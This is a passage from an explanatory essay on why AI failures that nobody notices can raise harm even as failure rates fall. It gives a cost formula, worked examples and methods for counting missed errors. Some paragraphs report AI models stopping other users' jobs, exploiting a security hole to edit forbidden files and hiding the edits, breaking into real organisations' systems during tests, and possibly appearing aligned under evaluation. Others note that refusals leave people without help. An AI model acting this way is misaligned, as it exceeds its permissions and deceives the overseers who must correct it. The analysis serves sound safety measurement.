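The study is good evidence against a hundredfold rise in effort, but weaker evidence against a modest one. Menzies and colleagues counted a delay as increasing effort only if fixing the defect in a late phase took more effort than in all the earlier phases combined, and many of their medians do rise slightly. Most of the projects were small, and all used a development method with frequent reviews, created by the employer of two of the researchers.

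The study also stops at delivery, when the software reaches its users and silent failures start to do harm. Menzies and colleagues mention engineers at Toshiba and IBM who reported that fixing a defect after delivery cost more than a hundred times as much, but those engineers did not supply their data. The effort needed to repair a defect also doesn't measure the damage it does. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a billing function for a gym ignored refunds. A programmer could probably fix that in fifteen minutes, whenever someone noticed it. But if the gym had used the function for a year, somebody would also have to work out which members it had overcharged and pay them back, including the ones who had left in annoyance.

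So the length of a delay is a fairly poor guide to the harm an error does. It matters more whether anyone relied on the error in the meantime and whether the error repeated. In Payne's case, the error became much harder for the courts to fix on the day the judge signed the order, because from then on only an appeal could undo it. Each extra month also mattered to Payne, who was in prison.

### When nobody notices, does it matter?

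A sceptic could say that if a failure mattered, somebody would notice. When a bridge falls down, investigators look for the cause and usually find it. On this view, the errors that nobody discovers are mostly small, and looking for them wastes money.

An unnoticed failure often does no harm. Plenty of office work goes into a folder that nobody opens again, and a wrong figure there doesn't matter. A market analysis might overstate a competitor's sales by 2% and lead to the same decision. Peterson, the chief justice, made a similar argument about invented citations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026) quotes him as calling the harm "relatively minimal so long as judges read the cases that are cited to them." His argument depends on that condition. A judge who reads the cases will notice the invented ones, but the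 judge in Payne's case apparently hadn't read them.

The argument is flawed because people can notice the harm a failure does without noticing the failure itself, and so blame the wrong thing. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points that the client didn't need to concede. A client who loses because of this will know they lost, but will probably blame the judge or conclude that the case was weak.

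The person harmed may also be unable to see what caused the harm. Shahid could read the order against her, look up the cases, and appeal, but a jobseeker who loses a payment because a consultant's analysis was wrong would see only that the payment was missing.

An unnoticed failure can cause harm years later. Suppose a clinic uses software that listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. A patient mentions that an antibiotic once made her throat swell, and the draft leaves this out. The doctor reads the draft between appointments, sees that everything in it is accurate, and signs it. Adding the allergy then would take ten seconds, because the doctor has just heard about it.

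Three years later, another doctor finds no allergy in her records and prescribes the antibiotic. If she reacts badly, everyone involved will notice. But the first doctor won't remember the conversation, and unless the clinic kept the recording, nobody can tell whether the software left out the allergy or she never mentioned it. The software's developer will probably never hear about it. Most omissions would end better, since a patient might mention the allergy again or never need the drug. But when one ends badly, the inquiry the sceptic relies on may find the wrong cause.

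Harm spread over many people may never be investigated. The 100 workers who each lose $41.75 a month together lose about $50,000 a year, but none loses enough to investigate.

### What visible failures and checking cost

Visible failures can also do harm when people can't get help elsewhere. If an assistant refuses to add up a worker's receipts, she can use the calculator on her phone. But if someone's father has accidentally taken his heart tablets twice, and a chatbot won't say at two in the morning whether this is dangerous, it helps very little that the refusal is obvious. Hicks points out that people who represent themselves in court often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. A chatbot that refused every legal question would spare them invented citations, but it might leave them with no help at all.

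Noticing offensive output doesn't prevent the harm. The Polish customer who received a slur recognised the failure and was insulted in the same moment. A public failure can also reach a very large audience before anyone switches the system off, as Tay's did.

Failures that somebody catches also take up time and money. By December 2025, judges were complaining that invented citations distracted them from the cases they had to decide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). When the Georgia appeals court listed the harms of fake opinions, it began with the opposing side's lost time and money, followed by the court's lost time.

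Checking everything in advance can be expensive too, and who pays for a missed error affects how much checking gets done. Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $200 an hour has a brief with 15 citations. Looking up whether each case exists takes about a minute with a free tool such as the one Hicks describes, so checking all 15 costs about $50. Reading each case carefully enough to see whether it supports the argument might take 20 minutes, or five hours and $1,000 for the whole brief.

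If the lawyer considers only a $2,500 fine like the one Lynch received, the quick lookup is worth doing if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing the fine, and the careful reading only if it has more than a 40% chance. A lawyer who reasoned this way would remove the invented cases but leave in the real ones that don't support the argument. At least half of the bad citations that Peterson listed in the Payne hearing were invented, although finding five cases that didn't exist should have been reason enough to read the others.

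Real lawyers can lose more than a fine, including their reputation and, as Leslie found, the right to appear before a court. But the calculation leaves out the person on the other side. If an unread case would force that person into a $20,000 appeal, careful reading with at least a 5% chance of preventing the appeal is worth at least $1,000 to the two of them together.

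## How stakes can rise while failure rates fall

Whether reading a cited case is worth a lawyer's time depends on how often citations are bad, how likely reading is to expose a bad one, and how much harm a bad one does if it goes unnoticed. The safety of relying on an AI system depends on the same three factors, so a lower failure rate doesn't guarantee that the system is safer to rely on.

The argument that stakes can rise anyway has three premises:

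1. An unnoticed failure costs more than a noticed one.
2. Reviewers notice a smaller share of a newer system's failures.
3. The drop in noticing outweighs the fall in the failure rate.

If all three premises are true, effective stakes, meaning the expected harm per task, rise. The first two establish only that the average failure now does more harm. A system with more harmful failures can still do less harm than its predecessor if it fails rarely enough, so the conclusion depends mostly on the third premise.

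### A formula and an invented example

The premises fit into one formula:

expected cost per task = r × [q × a + (1 − q) × b]

Here r is the failure rate and q is the chance that a failure is noticed. A noticed failure costs a on average, and an unnoticed one costs b. The square brackets contain the average cost per failure, and multiplying by r gives the average cost per task.

As an invented example, suppose a noticed failure does 1 unit of harm, perhaps a few minutes of lost time, and an unnoticed one does 20. An old system fails on 100 of every 1,000 tasks, and its users notice 90% of those failures. A new system fails on 40 of every 1,000, and its users notice 40% of those failures.

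| Per 1,000 tasks | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 40 |
| Noticed failures | 90 | 16 |
| Unnoticed failures | 10 | 24 |
| Cost of noticed failures | 90 | 16 |
| Cost of unnoticed failures | 200 | 480 |
| Total cost | 290 | 496 |

The failure rate falls by 60%, but total harm rises by 71% because the average failure now does 12.4 units of harm, up from 2.9. To do less total harm than the old system, the new one would have to fail on fewer than about 23 tasks in 1,000.

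The result also depends on how many failures users notice and how much the unnoticed ones cost. With 40 failures, the total cost would stay below 290 if users noticed more than about 67% of them. If they notice only 40%, the total rises only when an unnoticed failure costs more than about 5.3 times as much as a noticed one. The ratio is far higher for the expenses form, where a refusal costs the worker 50 cents of her time and a missing dinner costs her $41.75. It is far lower for a wrong figure in a report that nobody opens.

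Engineers have scored failures on similar quantities for decades, using a method called failure mode and effects analysis, which the trade magazine Quality Digest traces to a US military procedure of 1949. A team lists the ways a product or process could fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a "risk priority number" of up to 1,000, and the team usually deals with the highest numbers first. A rare fault that is hard to detect can therefore rank above a common, obvious one.

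Multiplying the scores is the weak part of the method because they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. A fault with scores of 9, 2 and 5 comes to 90, and so does one with scores of 3, 6 and 5, so the team would treat them as equally urgent even if the first could kill someone and the second would only scratch the paint. Quality Digest lists this problem under the heading "Bad math". *Economic impact failure mode and effects analysis* replaces the three scores with variables for the expected cost of a failure, which brings the method close to the formula above. Rates and costs can validly be multiplied, but somebody still has to estimate them, and a guess at b may be no better than a guess at severity.

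### Why a larger share of unnoticed failures isn't enough

It is tempting to conclude that stakes have risen whenever a larger share of failures goes unnoticed. That doesn't follow, and a little algebra shows what else has to happen. Let f be the number of failures in 1,000 tasks and u the number that nobody notices. The other f − u are noticed, so

cost = a × (f − u) + b × u = a × f + (b − a) × u

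Every failure costs a, and every unnoticed failure costs an extra b − a. If f falls while a and b stay the same, the first term, a × f, also falls. Because b is larger than a, the second term can rise only if u rises. The total cost can therefore rise only if the absolute number of unnoticed failures rises.

In the invented example, the first term falls from 100 to 40, but the second rises from 190 to 456 because unnoticed failures increase from 10 to 24. Having 60 fewer failures lowers the total cost by 60 units, and each additional unnoticed failure adds 19, so four additional unnoticed failures would have been enough to push the total above its old level.

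The expenses assistant's refusals dropped from 10 in 100 requests to 1, while its wrong totals stayed at 2. If nobody ever catches a wrong total, the share of failures that go unnoticed rises from 17% to 67%, but the cost of failures per 100 requests falls by 5%, from $88.50 to $84.00. That is a much smaller improvement than the developer suggested in its announcement.

Three wrong totals in every 100 requests, instead of two, would reverse this result. The failure rate would be 4%, a third of what it was, but the cost would be $125.75.

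The number of unnoticed failures can also grow without the assistant making any more mistakes. Suppose that the worker and her manager together catch 28% of the old version's wrong totals, as in the earlier calculation, and that catching one costs about as much as a refusal. The old version then costs $65.40 per 100 requests. If both of them stop checking because the new version seems so much better, the new version costs $84.00, or 28% more, even though it gets exactly as many totals wrong.

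Fixing the refusals lowers the average chance that a failure is noticed, even if people are no worse at catching wrong totals, because everybody noticed the refusals. A drop in the average is therefore weak evidence that failures have become harder to see. Comparing the number of wrong totals that get through before and after the fix is much more informative.

### The evidence each premise needs

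The best evidence for the first premise would compare similar failures, some caught before anyone relied on the result and others caught afterward. The invented-citation cases in Georgia and elsewhere support the premise for errors that people act on. Estimates of b will always be uncertain because they can use only the failures that someone eventually discovered.

Testing the second premise requires a count of the failures that reviewers missed, which ordinary records don't contain. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends testing reviewers on new cases that someone else has already judged, and planting errors where natural ones are too rare. Nuclear plants similarly use simulated emergencies to requalify operators. To compare two AI systems this way, researchers would need to plant the kinds of mistakes that each system makes. If they planted the old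 system's mistakes in both systems' output, they would learn how alert the reviewers are but not whether the new system's mistakes are harder to spot.

Such a test also has to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers catch 67 of 100 planted errors. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 76%. In the invented example, with 40 failures per 1,000 tasks, the cost would be about 360 at the low end of that range and about 220 at the high end. The old system's cost was 290, so the test couldn't show whether the stakes had gone up or down, though it could easily distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 40%.

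A person who notices an AI's error may replace it with another wrong answer, which prevents very little harm. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 61% of participants adopted the AI's suggestion on questions it had got wrong. Those who rejected it did better, but only 28.9% of their own answers were right. The AI had low confidence on these questions, so they were probably hard. Even so, *q* in the formula should count a failure as noticed only if somebody notices it in time and does something useful about it, or else *a* has to include what happens when they don't.

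How often an AI tool is wrong is separate from how easily a reviewer can find its errors. Ahuja (2026) measured both in *The Checking Problem*, using four AI models and six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting terms from fund documents and checking whether an account balances. The models got 3.8% of the scored items wrong with plain instructions, and 5.2% wrong when the instructions also required them to cite a source and state their confidence in each item.

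But the plain answers didn't show a reviewer where the errors were, so the reviewer had to check everything. When the models stated their confidence, the reviewer could start with the doubtful items and check about 49% of the output. In 17 of 20 configurations, this kept the remaining errors within 1% of all items. The difference in accuracy may be due to chance, since the study was small. On summaries of real filings, the models' stated confidence was close to useless for telling correct output from errors.

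Ahuja's results don't suggest that accurate tools are worse at revealing their mistakes. Twenty-five set-ups could produce a fully correct result once but failed a stricter standard for regular use. Of these, 22 weren't accurate enough and 15 had uninformative confidence, but none failed because of uninformative confidence alone.

Supporting the third premise requires all four quantities for both systems, measured in the same way on comparable tasks. A change in measurement can easily have a larger effect than a real improvement. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes from three AI products that draft doctors' notes. The share of notes flagged for errors rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A developer that switched from the second standard to the first could announce that flagged notes had fallen by about 70%, more than in the invented example, without changing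 the product.

### When reviewers change how much they check

The formula uses a fixed chance of notice, but that chance probably depends on the failure rate, because people check less when they rarely find anything wrong. If failures fall from 100 to 40, the number of unnoticed failures rises only if the share that goes unnoticed grows by more than a factor of 2.5. If that share starts at 10%, it has to pass 25% before the cost can rise at all, and about 33% before the cost rises with the invented costs.

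In the experiments on searching for rare targets, a tenfold drop in targets less than doubled the share that people missed, so the total number missed still fell.

Reviewers of AI work may do worse than that because they also change how they review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced programmers who supervise coding agents by trusting that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. A reviewer who now reads plans instead of code won't see a mistake that appears only in the code, however alert she is.

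Checking less isn't necessarily a mistake, however. The formula leaves out the effort of checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes it in a mathematical model of a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI and how thoroughly to verify the result. In the model, more thorough checks catch more errors but take more effort, and the worker has to redo the task when a check finds an error.

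Counting the time spent on checks weakens the argument considerably. Suppose the worker knows how often the assistant is wrong, spends her own time checking and bears the whole cost of any error. When the assistant improves, she could check exactly as before and be better off because there would be fewer errors. She would check less only if that left her better off still. More errors may then get past her, but her total cost, including her time, can't rise. In the expenses example, the workers who used to add up their totals save about $9 worth of time and the manager saves perhaps $5, which reduces the increase of $18.60 per 100 requests to a net loss of under $5.

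A falling failure rate can make things worse overall only if something in that picture is wrong. The worker may overestimate how reliable the assistant is, perhaps because she has never found out about the errors she accepted. Another possibility is that the new errors are harder to find with the same amount of checking.

The third is that somebody else bears the harm from the errors, as with the lawyer who weighs only the fine against the time spent reading. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this problem across a whole economy, where the cost of automating work falls quickly but the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time. Each user then has a rational reason to use unverified AI systems even though this harms others, and "hidden debt accumulates" while measured activity rises. The model is theoretical, not based on measurements, and assumes that verification stays mostly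 human. Cheap automated checks against independent records would weaken its argument.

Reviewers can also lose the ability to check the AI's work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes a hypothetical organisation that catches 91.1% of errors with an automated checker and 50.0% without it, at the same rate of false alarms. With 40 failures per 1,000 tasks and the invented costs, an outage of the checker would raise the cost from about 108 to 420, with no change in the AI's failure rate to warn anyone. To catch 90% of errors without the checker, the organisation would need about 3.4 times its current checking capability, as measured in the illustration.

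Rare failures also make a system harder to audit. *The Verification Tax* (2026) analyses how many test cases with known answers an auditor needs to confirm that a model's stated confidence matches its real accuracy. If the audit has to be precise relative to the model's error rate, the number needed grows at least as fast as the inverse square of that rate. When errors fall from 10% to 4%, the auditor needs about six times as many cases. Tests of human reviewers can avoid part of this problem by using seeded errors, because the tester decides how many to plant.

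### Larger tasks and more serious failures

The proof above also assumes that a and b stay the same. If people trust a better system with more important work, an unnoticed failure may cost more than before, and the total cost can rise even though fewer failures go unnoticed. The table uses the invented example again, with a noticed failure still costing 1.

| System | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Share noticed | Cost of an unnoticed failure | Total cost |
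|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 90% | 20 | 290 |
| Fewer failures, nothing else changed | 40 | 90% | 20 | 116 |
| Fewer failures, noticed less often | 40 | 70% | 20 | 268 |
| Fewer failures, more important work | 40 | 90% | 40 | 196 |
| All of these changes | 40 | 70% | 40 | 508 |

Neither the drop in noticing nor the shift to more important work would raise the cost above 290 by itself, but together they raise it to 508. Someone who evaluated each change separately could find both tolerable and miss the combined effect.

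In April 2026, Anthropic made this kind of argument about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the "best-aligned model" it had released, meaning that the model's behaviour came closest to what Anthropic intended. But Anthropic also said the model likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in greater danger because people hire the better guide for harder climbs.

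The reasons it gave match the terms of the formula fairly well. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts against the user's wishes, which raises b. It also tends to use methods that an average user finds less intuitive, and because it works well alone, users have an incentive to watch it less closely. Both of these lower q. Reckless or destructive actions were rarer than with earlier models, but their consequences tended to be more dramatic.

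In one incident, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop a single evaluation job on a shared server, and it stopped every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. This was a more harmful failure but not a silent one, since the people whose jobs stopped would presumably have noticed. In another, an early version used a security hole to edit files it wasn't allowed to edit, then kept the changes out of the files' change history. Nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents Anthropic saw in internal use came from versions before the final one.

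Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released alongside the model, rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating is a judgement, and Anthropic doesn't publish numbers that could be put into the formula. The report separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring, which is close to separating r from 1 − q. But it considers only actions that are contrary to the model's intended character or plainly undesirable, so it leaves out honest mistakes such as a wrong expenses total.

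Later releases fit the pattern less neatly. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment, but rated its alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. In September, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" with Claude Mythos 5.1, because incidents had left it less certain. Mythos 5.1 also did slightly worse than one of the Opus models in Anthropic's automated tests of misaligned behaviour, so the measured rate did not fall as the risk rose. The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

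In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz raised a different doubt about the April claim. A very capable model has the incentive and the ability to appear aligned, so good results may partly reflect how well it presents itself. If so, the true r would have fallen less than the measured one, and the mountaineering comparison would overstate the guide's caution.

### Harm per task, per hour and in total

The formula gives the harm per task, which is hard to compare between systems when their tasks differ in size. Suppose the old system's tasks would each take a person 15 minutes and the new system's four hours. If the harm per task rises by 71%, as in the first example, the harm per hour of work replaced falls by about 89%, because each new task replaces as much work as 16 old ones, so the person delegating the work could reasonably be pleased with the change.

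Neither comparison is always right. For a company choosing between two systems to do the same year's accounts, harm per hour of work replaced makes more sense. For a person who might lose a benefit payment because of one wrong decision, the amount of other work the system did that day doesn't matter. Anyone claiming that effective stakes have risen should specify what they count as a task. Comparing both systems on the same set of tasks avoids the problem, but it misses the effect of delegating larger tasks, which needs a separate estimate.

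Total harm is the average harm per task multiplied by the number of tasks, so it can rise because people use a system more. If a new system causes 145 units of harm per 1,000 tasks instead of 290, and people use it for three times as many tasks, total harm rises from 290 units to 435 even though the average harm per task has halved. The benefits will usually have tripled too.

This claim is separate from the argument in the three premises, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other. For example, a rise in court cases with invented citations could mean that lawyers' AI tools were getting worse, that more people were using them or that judges were checking citations more closely. Dividing the number of these cases by the number of AI-assisted filings would help separate these explanations, but lawyers don't always disclose when they use AI.

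## What measured failure rates leave out

Dividing the number of invented-citation cases by the number of AI-assisted filings would still miss every invented case that no judge noticed. Published failure rates have the same problem. A measured rate is the share of tasks in which some instrument, such as a complaints form or an automated test, records a failure. If the instrument raises no false alarms, then

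measured rate = true rate × chance that the instrument records a failure

If an AI system's true failures rise from 50 to 60 per 1,000 tasks while the chance of recording each one falls from 80% to 40%, the expected number of recorded failures falls from 40 to 24.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of recording each one | 80% | 40% |
| Recorded failures | 40 | 24 |
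| Unrecorded failures | 10 | 36 |

The measured rate falls by 40%, although the system fails more often and the number of unrecorded failures more than triples.

The chance that a failure is recorded also differs from the chance that someone notices it. The shop owner who closed the window without complaining noticed the failure, but no instrument recorded it. A yearly audit might record a wrong expenses total that nobody noticed in time.

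### What each instrument can see

Complaints and ratings come from the people who know what they wanted. A worker who remembers paying for dinner can report, even months later, a mistake that no developer thought to test for. But users can report only the failures they recognise, and they often don't report even those. In the large chat sample that Potts and Sudhof studied, users openly signalled only 12% of failures. Ratings can also mislead, as they did when users liked GPT-4o's flattery.

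Benchmarks, which are sets of automatically marked tasks, can catch wrong answers that would fool a user, provided the marking program has the right answer, but they miss whatever the marking doesn't cover. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, AI models fix real bugs in open-source software. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research group METR, four maintainers, who decide which changes go into such software, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements. Some of their objections were only about style, but others were that the fix did not work or broke something else.

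The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and they could not respond to the maintainers' comments, as human programmers normally can. Their benchmark scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' approval rate. METR treats this as weak evidence because the difference is unclear when only the leading models at each date are compared.

Old benchmarks can also become contaminated, which usually means that their tasks or solutions have got into models' training data. A model that remembers the answers will fail less often on the benchmark but no less often at work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called that benchmark "increasingly contaminated".

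AI graders can read every output and find an error on page nine that no user would reach. They are weak when they have only the agent's own account to go on, as Advani's judges did, and their counts depend heavily on which model does the grading. In *One note in three*, two AI graders from different developers checked the same 115 doctors' notes under the same strict instructions. One found errors in 28% of the notes and the other in 55%.

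Developers also test models in artificial situations before release and publish the results. Because they can read the model's reasoning and every action it took, they can find behaviour that an ordinary user would never see, such as an agent hiding its changes to a file. But they find it only in situations that somebody thought to build. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested models on an exercise that gave mixed signals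 about whether the situation was real and had no solution within its scope.

Developers can estimate how likely they are to meet a kind of failure that their tests haven't shown. The standard method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is to count the kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once and divide by the number of runs. If 2,000 test runs include six such kinds, each in a different run, the chance that the next run will show a new kind is about 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%. This works because if you set aside any one run, it shows a kind of failure missing from the other 1,999 only if that kind appeared once, which is true of six runs.

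*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea so that a developer can check the result after every run and stop testing once the risk is low enough. The method still needs a reliable way to recognise each failure. A cheap AI grader can do part of that work, but the developer also needs some verdicts from a trustworthy source. The method does not count a kind of failure that passes for success every time.

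Incident databases record harm that has already come to light, mostly through the press, so they can include silent failures that someone discovered long afterwards. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 109 entries that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026. Ten concern documents that people could no longer trust, including a South African draft policy on AI whose references were apparently fictitious.

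AI incident databases miss failures that nobody recognised and the many that nobody reported. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that they also overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations. Their totals depend on what they count as an incident and how they search. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when the OECD's similar database held 9,218. Neither figure can be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks AI systems did in the same period.

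### Planting known mistakes

The most direct way to find out how many failures an instrument misses is to test it with seeded errors. Suppose a company wants to know how well its managers check expense forms. It changes the totals on 100 correct forms and mixes them with the ordinary forms over several months. It counts how many the managers reject and removes the rest before anyone pays them. If the managers reject 60 of the 100 and also find 30 real errors in the same months, the estimated number of real errors is 30 / 0.60 = 50, so they missed about 20.

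A test that plants errors should also include correct work, because a manager who rejects everything would catch every error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses four copies of each scientific paper to test AI systems that review research. One copy is clean, to measure false alarms, and the other three contain four planted errors each. Putting all twelve errors in one copy would have made it much worse than a typical paper. The errors range from subtle to blatant, so the results can show which ones the AI reviewers miss.

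Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information whose absence a careful reader should have noticed. One paper, for example, no longer stated that the researchers had reported everything they measured, and none of the systems flagged this. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and GPT-5.5 produced 512 comments to catch its 71 errors.

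With both a catch rate and a false-alarm check, a measured rate can be corrected. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in 2,500 published papers about AI. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of papers they had written themselves, and the checker found 60%. The corrected figure is

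4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper

The correction is accurate only if the checker finds natural mistakes at the same rate as planted ones. The true figure is about 4.3 mistakes per paper if the checker finds 90% of natural mistakes, and about 12.9 if it finds 30%.

The person running the test decides how hard the planted errors are to find. The models found almost everything in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler over several rounds, partly by deleting text. The final score of 71 therefore reflects the difficulty Litvak chose as well as the model's ability. If the errors in real papers are mostly easier to find than these, the test overstates how often reviewers miss them. A test made up of blatant errors would tend to understate the miss rate.

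### Auditing a random sample

Experts can also examine a random sample of finished work in depth. The sample has to include work that everyone accepted, because that is where the silent failures are. Suppose an AI system completes 10,000 tasks and users complain, correctly, about 100 of them. Experts then check 200 of the other 9,900 and find that 10 are wrong. That 5% rate suggests about 495 unnoticed failures, or 595 failures in total, of which users reported only about 17%. With a sample of 200, the true rate among the unreported tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%, so users may have reported between 10% and 27% of the failures.

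*One note in three* combined a broad search by AI with random checks by clinicians. An AI model went through each of the 565 notes twelve times, usually looking for one particular kind of error, and flagged 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to examine further. Two other AI reviewers then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. The remaining 618 findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Some of the notes recorded a physical examination supposedly done during a telephone call.

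A physician on the research team then looked at 21 randomly chosen findings mixed with nine errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, without knowing which were which, and agreed with 20 of the 21. A clinician from outside the team agreed with all 12 findings in a different sample.

These results suggest that the 618 findings are mostly real, but the clinicians also judged as real all 13 errors they saw that the AI reviewers had rejected. The AI reviewers may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever error they are shown. The AI reviewers rejected 1,697 errors that they rated as highly important. If three quarters of those are real, the number of findings triples. Another reason the paper calls 31.3% a floor is that the reviewers never saw errors that all twelve searches missed.

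Experts can also be too strict. METR mixed 47 human-written fixes in with the AI-written ones without telling the maintainers which were which. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers would now have accepted only 68%. METR therefore scored the AI models relative to that figure, so a model with an approval rate of 34% gets a score of 50%. Without this adjustment, the AI's measured failure rate would have included disagreements that also arise over people's work.

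### Going back to old work

Records can reveal failures that nobody reported at the time. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching the transcripts of 141,006 test runs, which it did only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The search missed a batch of transcripts, and when Anthropic checked those in August 2026, it found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

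The four known incidents worked like seeded errors, and the scan caught all of them. But a scan that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The test was also easier than a real search, since Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

Stronger models can also regrade old work. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they argue that it can do this reliably because it is so much more capable. Proof from the newer model is better evidence than its opinion. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) had agents re-examine programs that had passed the official tests for programming problems, and confirmed 589 faulty ones, each with an input that made the program crash or give a wrong answer.

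Regrading works best for systems that are already out of date. Potts and Sudhof point out that no model is much stronger than the newest ones, so estimating their silent failures may have to wait until a stronger model can grade them.

### Comparing what two reviewers found

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they missed by comparing their lists. Suppose they separately check the same long report. The first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 40, or 30%. If she finds 30% of all errors, her 30 must be 30% of the total:

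estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together they found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so they missed about 42. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections.

The estimate is rough when the lists share only a few errors. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses the method to count betting markets, gives a formula that corrects for small samples and another for the uncertainty. Applied to the two reviewers, these formulas give a total of about 97 errors, with a plausible range of 65 to 129, so the reviewers may have missed as few as 7 or as many as 71.

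Shared blind spots cause a more serious problem. Suppose the report does contain 100 errors, but 50 of them are omissions that neither reviewer looks for. The first reviewer finds 40 of the other 50, and the second finds 30. If they work independently, about 40 × 30 / 50 = 24 errors will be found by both. The formula gives a total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The reviewers have found 46 different errors and will conclude that they missed about 4, when they missed 54.

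AI reviewers could easily miss the same errors. None of Litvak's systems caught the seven omissions, so comparing their lists would not have suggested that those seven existed. Incident databases can also depend on the same sources. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines aviation accident records from many countries, omits an overlap estimate because its lists weren't independent. An estimate based on two AI incident databases would have the same weakness, since one newspaper story can put an incident into both.

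The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on the figures and the other on the wording, they might have only 6 errors in common, and the formula would give a total of 200. The same thing happens if they describe an error so differently that nobody matches the two entries.

Running one AI reviewer twice doesn't solve the problem. In *PROBE* (2026), which tests how well coding agents find bugs, only about 60% of the bugs that one run reported also turned up in another. By the two-reviewer formula, each run would therefore find about 60% of all the bugs. But the results fit a stable core of bugs that most runs find and an endless supply of rare ones that few runs find, so we may learn very little from the 60% about how many bugs remain.

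### When the measured rate rises

Better monitoring finds more failures, so the measured failure rate can rise while a system improves. If true failures fall from 60 to 40 per 1,000 tasks and the chance of recording each one rises from 40% to 90%, the measured rate rises from 24 to 36 per 1,000.

This makes trends in incident databases hard to interpret. Many of the 109 entries that Atherton described were older incidents, including one from 2023, that Atherton found by searching news sources in Southeastern Europe and the Balkans. The database added another 148 entries between May and July 2026, but the increase alone doesn't show that AI systems were behaving worse.

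Press attention can change too. Research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* found that news coverage per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even as accidents became rarer. The OECD reports that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share could have fallen because AI systems cause less harm, or only because journalists write much more about AI.

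A company that has kept its old system's outputs can tell whether a rise in recorded failures comes from a better instrument or a worse system. Applying the new instrument to the old outputs would record 54 failures per 1,000 tasks, compared with 36 for the new system, which shows the true improvement of one third. The comparison is fair only if the instrument is equally good at recognising both systems' failures. If the new system's mistakes look more like finished work, the same instrument's chance of recording a failure can fall from 80% to 40%.

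## Whether newer models fail more quietly

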